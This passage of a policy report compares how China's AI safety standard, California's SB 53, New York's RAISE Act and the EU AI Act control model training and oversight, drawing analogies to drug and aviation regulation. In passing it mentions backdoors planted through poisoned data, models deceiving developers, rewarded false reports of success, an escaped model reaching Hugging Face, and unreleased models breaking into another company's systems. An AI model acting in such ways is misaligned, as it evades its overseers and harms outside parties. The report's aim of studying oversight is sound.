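| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
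| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 test questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The standard also affects the training objective, because developers must treat the safety of the model's raw output as one of the main measures of its quality during training. They must regularly look for backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) and remove any they find, for instance by fine-tuning. If monitoring reveals a safety problem after the model is released, they must train it further to improve it.

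The figures for data show that numerical rules are practical, even for very large datasets. Suppose Alder's 15 trillion training tokens came from 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. If 4% of them were unacceptable, a random sample of 4,000 would normally estimate that share to within

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 4,000) ≈ 0.6 percentage points.

The precision depends almost entirely on the sample size, so a sample of 4,000 items is nearly as precise for 15 billion documents as for a million.

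But a pass rate limits only the overall share of unacceptable documents. A dataset that barely passed the manual check could still contain 600 million of them, and a saboteur might need very few to plant a backdoor. The method also requires assessors to recognise a bad item by looking at it. They can do this with a violent image, but not with representativeness, which depends on the whole dataset, or with the harmless-looking examples in *Knowingly Wrong* that made models misaligned.

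The standard also serves political ends. The first group of its 31 risk categories concerns "socialist core values" and includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a draft companion standard on training data, notes that the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. None of the 31 categories names hacking, biological weapons or loss of human control, so Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material went beyond the list.

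Some of the rules resemble European ones. Developers must respect robots.txt and must have consent or another legal basis before training on people's personal information. The companion standard goes further and requires every data sample to carry a record of its source, such as a web address or dataset name, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted data security specifications for generative artificial intelligence pre-training standards*. An inspector could use these records to check a developer's account of its data, which is much harder with the EU's public summaries.

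How strictly China applies the standard is uncertain. The catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) classes it as "recommended", and the pass marks for training data appear in an appendix labelled "for reference". But the standard is meant to support the registration of AI services, and Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* shows how an earlier draft filled in the details of China's binding 2023 rules. A developer that ignores the standard could therefore have trouble registering. CSET's translators doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and MiniMax also helped draft the standard, so the government did not set the limits alone.

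### Regulating the developer in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to any developer who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, even if the developer never sells it. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. As Pistillo notes, the framework must cover catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use" of the developer's models. This includes the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months.

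Cedar, the invented model that never leaves its Californian developer, was trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below SB 53's threshold. With three times as much training compute, it would use 1.08 × 10²⁶ and SB 53 would apply. California would then require a framework and regular summaries from the developer, even though EU law probably doesn't apply to the model at all.

But SB 53 leaves most decisions to the company, which sets its own risk thresholds, chooses its tests and decides which safeguards are enough. The law does not restrict training data or rewards. Kwon and Casper point out that the state receives summaries instead of the underlying test results, and that nobody independently verifies them.

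The reporting rule is also narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although some cases in which a model deceives its developer also count. An escape like the one that reached Hugging Face could therefore go unreported. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of a $20 billion annual turnover.

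New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach and also covers internal use. Kwon and Casper identify three differences: developers must register with the state, they have 72 hours to report an incident, and employees who report problems get no special protection. New York would learn from registration which companies to watch, but not which models they run internally.

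### The laws side by side

| Law | Legal trigger | What officials inspect | Who sets the limits | Reach abroad | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines law | Making drugs for the US market | Factories, records and samples | The FDA and official drug standards, with methods left to the company | Inspections by consent, backed by import bans | Seizure, court orders, prosecution |
| Aviation law | Seeking approval for an aircraft | The design, development records and the company | Authorities, using industry standards | Authorities review each other's approvals | No approval, or grounding |
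| China's AI standard | Offering a service to the public in China | Data samples, records and answers | Government and industry together | Authorities can block foreign services | Trouble registering, or suspension under the binding rules |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Developing a very large model | Frameworks, summaries and incident reports | The developer | Limited by each state's jurisdiction | SB 53: up to $1 million per violation |
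| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Selling or using the system in the EU | Data, records and sometimes premises | Lawmakers in general terms, then mostly the provider | Any provider that sells in the EU | Fines, withdrawal or recall |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Mainly placing the model on the EU market | Documents and, on request, the model | Mostly the provider | Any provider that sells in the EU, without power to inspect sites | Fines, restriction, withdrawal or recall |

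Like the AI Act, American medicines law depends on access to a market, since a factory that never supplies Americans can ignore the FDA. The AI Act's link to EU sales therefore doesn't explain why it has so little control over training. Medicines law works better largely because people know more about how production goes wrong and inspectors can see the problems for themselves.

Chemists understand why a dirty machine can contaminate pills. AI developers know some comparable facts, such as that rewarding a model's false reports of success encourages more of them. But they often can't predict how a dataset or reward will change a model's behaviour, so regulators could confidently require or forbid fewer steps in training a model than in making pills.

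Records are a more promising basis for control. The computers used for training can automatically log the data, code and rewards behind each version of a model. An inspector could examine those logs remotely, while the FDA has to send people to look at equipment. A company could still delete or alter its logs, so the law would have to specify what to keep and penalize tampering. The AI Act requires descriptions of training but not complete logs.

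The FDA also benefits from repetition, because a factory makes the same tablet in batch after batch. Inspectors who visit in March learn something useful about the tablets the factory will make in April. A leading AI developer trains few very large models and changes its methods each time. Inspectors who examine one run afterward may therefore learn little about the next, and regulators would learn more by watching a run as it happens. Kwon and Casper give two precedents for such early access. American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit their plans for human trials before the trials begin.

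Officials can set limits for a company when they can define a bad result, as China has done for content. To set limits on dangerous abilities, regulators would first need tests they trust.

Finally, the FDA can stop a shipment at the border. The EU can order a company to stop serving European customers, but that threat has little force if the company uses the model only internally. Unlike a badly made pill, a model can harm outsiders without leaving the company that made it. OpenAI's unreleased models, for example, broke into another company's systems. To control that risk, a government needs authority over the developer, which California has, as well as inspectors and safety limits, which California's law does not provide.
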